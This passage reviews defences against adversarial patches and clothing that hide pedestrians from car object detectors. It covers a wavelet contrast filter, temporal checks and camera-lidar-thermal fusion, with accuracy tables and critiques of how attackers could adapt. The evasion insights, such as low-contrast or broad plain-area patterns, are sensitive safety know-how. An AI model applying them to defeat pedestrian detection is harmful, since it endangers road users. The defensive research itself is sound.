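Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, designed a defence for full garments as well as patches. They found that both kinds of pattern have stronger contrasts than ordinary parts of photographs, in fine detail and in most of the broader shapes. Their software uses a wavelet transform to split a grey version of the image into details of different sizes. For a block of four pixels, with $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, it calculates

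$$D_h=\frac{b+d-a-c}{2},\qquad D_v=\frac{c+d-a-b}{2},\qquad D_d=\frac{a+d-b-c}{2}$$

The terms $D_h$, $D_v$ and $D_d$ measure the contrast from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. The overall contrast is $F=\sqrt{D_h^2+D_v^2+D_d^2}$. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a block with a left half of 0.2 and a right half of 0.8 has an $F$ of 0.6. If the halves are 0.50 and 0.55, $F$ is 0.05.

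The defence then works as follows:

1. The software averages $F$ over neighbouring blocks and flags areas where it exceeds 0.17.
2. It combines each block into one value and repeats the calculation on the coarser image, which reveals broader shapes.
3. It blurs all flagged areas in the original image.
4. The detector processes the original and three versions blurred after one, two and three rounds, and the software merges the boxes.

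Blurring suppresses the pattern but leaves the rough colours of the clothes, so more of the person remains than after masking. With too many rounds, the defence would still flag the outline of a small, distant person and blur the whole body, so the detector also processes the versions with fewer rounds.

An attacker can avoid the filter with a low-contrast pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined it with a detector trained on faint noise. They tried three adaptive attacks on the 2019 type of patch: optimising through the filter, penalising strong contrasts, and restricting the pattern to a narrow range of brightness. The narrow range worked best against the filter alone, and the contrast penalty worked best against the combination. The table gives digital AP on Faster R-CNN, with attacks adapted to each defence:

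| Defence | No attack | 2019 patch | T-shirt patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Filter only | 96.3 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training only | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Both | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

The filter alone did little against full textures, but it added 41 points to adversarial training against AdvTexture and 15 against AdvCaT. The combination still protected less well against clothes than against the 2019 patch. *PBCAT* reached 56.4 against AdvCaT without a filter. The filter raised AP against AdvCaT by less than two points on YOLOv8.

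The researchers reason that a pattern with weak contrasts must be a small change to the image, which adversarial training can handle. But they prove only the reverse, that small changes produce weak contrasts. Turning a whole white sleeve black is a large change that creates no contrast inside the sleeve. Whether the combination can withstand patterns made of broad plain areas therefore needs to be tested.

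The physical test used existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, with 192 frames for each. The combined defence reached an AP of 100 for both, but adversarial training alone reached 99 and 100. Those clothes were optimised against an undefended detector, which was the easy case in the October study. All the results against attackers who knew the defence come from images.

The full method takes 56.8 ms per image on one graphics card, compared with 22.5 ms without the filter. A version that processes only one blurred image takes 23.3 ms, but its AP against the 2019 patch is 79 rather than 88. *PBCAT*, the October study and this defence share several researchers, some of whom helped design AdvTexture and AdvCaT, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

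### Checking earlier frames

When a patch suddenly makes several objects disappear, the detector's output changes abruptly. Mu's defence, ADAV, checks for this by comparing the current output with the output from half a second earlier. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the software finds the pixels that contributed most to the difference, masks them and runs the detector again.

The test used 100 dashcam videos, each with and without a digitally added moving patch. ADAV recognised 95% of the frames with a large patch but only 52% of those with a small one. In the large-patch test, 17% of its alarms were false. ADAV raised mean AP under attack from 0.22 to 0.36 but lowered it on clean frames from 0.46 to 0.44. It processed 56 clean frames per second but only 20 attacked ones. The test included no printed patterns or patterned clothing.

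Clothing is likely to be harder for such a check to detect. ADAV's test patches suppressed most or all objects in view, whereas a shirt hides one person and changes the overall output much less. ADAV also relies on the earlier output being correct. If the detector has missed a pedestrian ever since they came into view, the two outputs agree and the check does not flag anything. Clothes like those in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* could evade the check this way, because researchers optimised them to hide the wearer throughout entire walking videos.

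*AD$^2$* (2026) proposes a trained network that checks successive frames and cameras with overlapping views. This should help when an attacker tampers with one camera's image. But a shirt is part of the scene, so every camera facing the wearer records the same pattern, and they may all miss the person.

Attackers can also adapt to these checks. *FlyTrap* (2025), which studies systems that follow a chosen target with a camera, describes attacks optimised to keep the false output consistent over time and between models. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports that patches misled driving models based on language models for an average of 6 to 8 frames in a row, and concludes that filtering over time is ineffective. That conclusion is too broad, because the result depends on how long the tracker waits before dropping a person. One that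 waits for five or six missed frames would often fail, but one that waits for 40 would usually keep track of a person it had already registered.

### Checking other sensors

Lidar and radar are more promising defences because ordinary printed ink should barely affect them, but no one has yet measured how often they would save someone in an adversarial shirt. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) proposes comparing camera and lidar data but doesn't report how well this works. Its attack used black fabric that absorbs near-infrared light to hide surfaces from lidar, so a special material can weaken that sensor too.

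Adding a thermal camera does not reliably stop adversarial clothing. In physical tests reported in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, clothes designed for both sensors evaded several kinds of detector that combine visible and thermal images. An ordinary printed shirt would hardly change the thermal image, so the second sensor still forces an attacker to make a more elaborate garment.

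How much a second sensor helps also depends on what the car does when only one sensor detects the wearer. In a hypothetical example, the camera misses the wearer in 90% of frames and the lidar in 10%, independently of each other. A car that accepts a detection from either sensor misses the wearer in 9% of frames, while a car that requires a detection from both misses them in 91%, slightly more than with the camera alone.

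Accepting a detection from either sensor increases false detections. If each sensor reports a nonexistent object in 1% of frames, the car receives a false object in about 2% of frames, compared with 0.01% if both must agree. Engineers who want fewer needless stops therefore have a reason to require agreement, but that would restore most of the shirt's effect.
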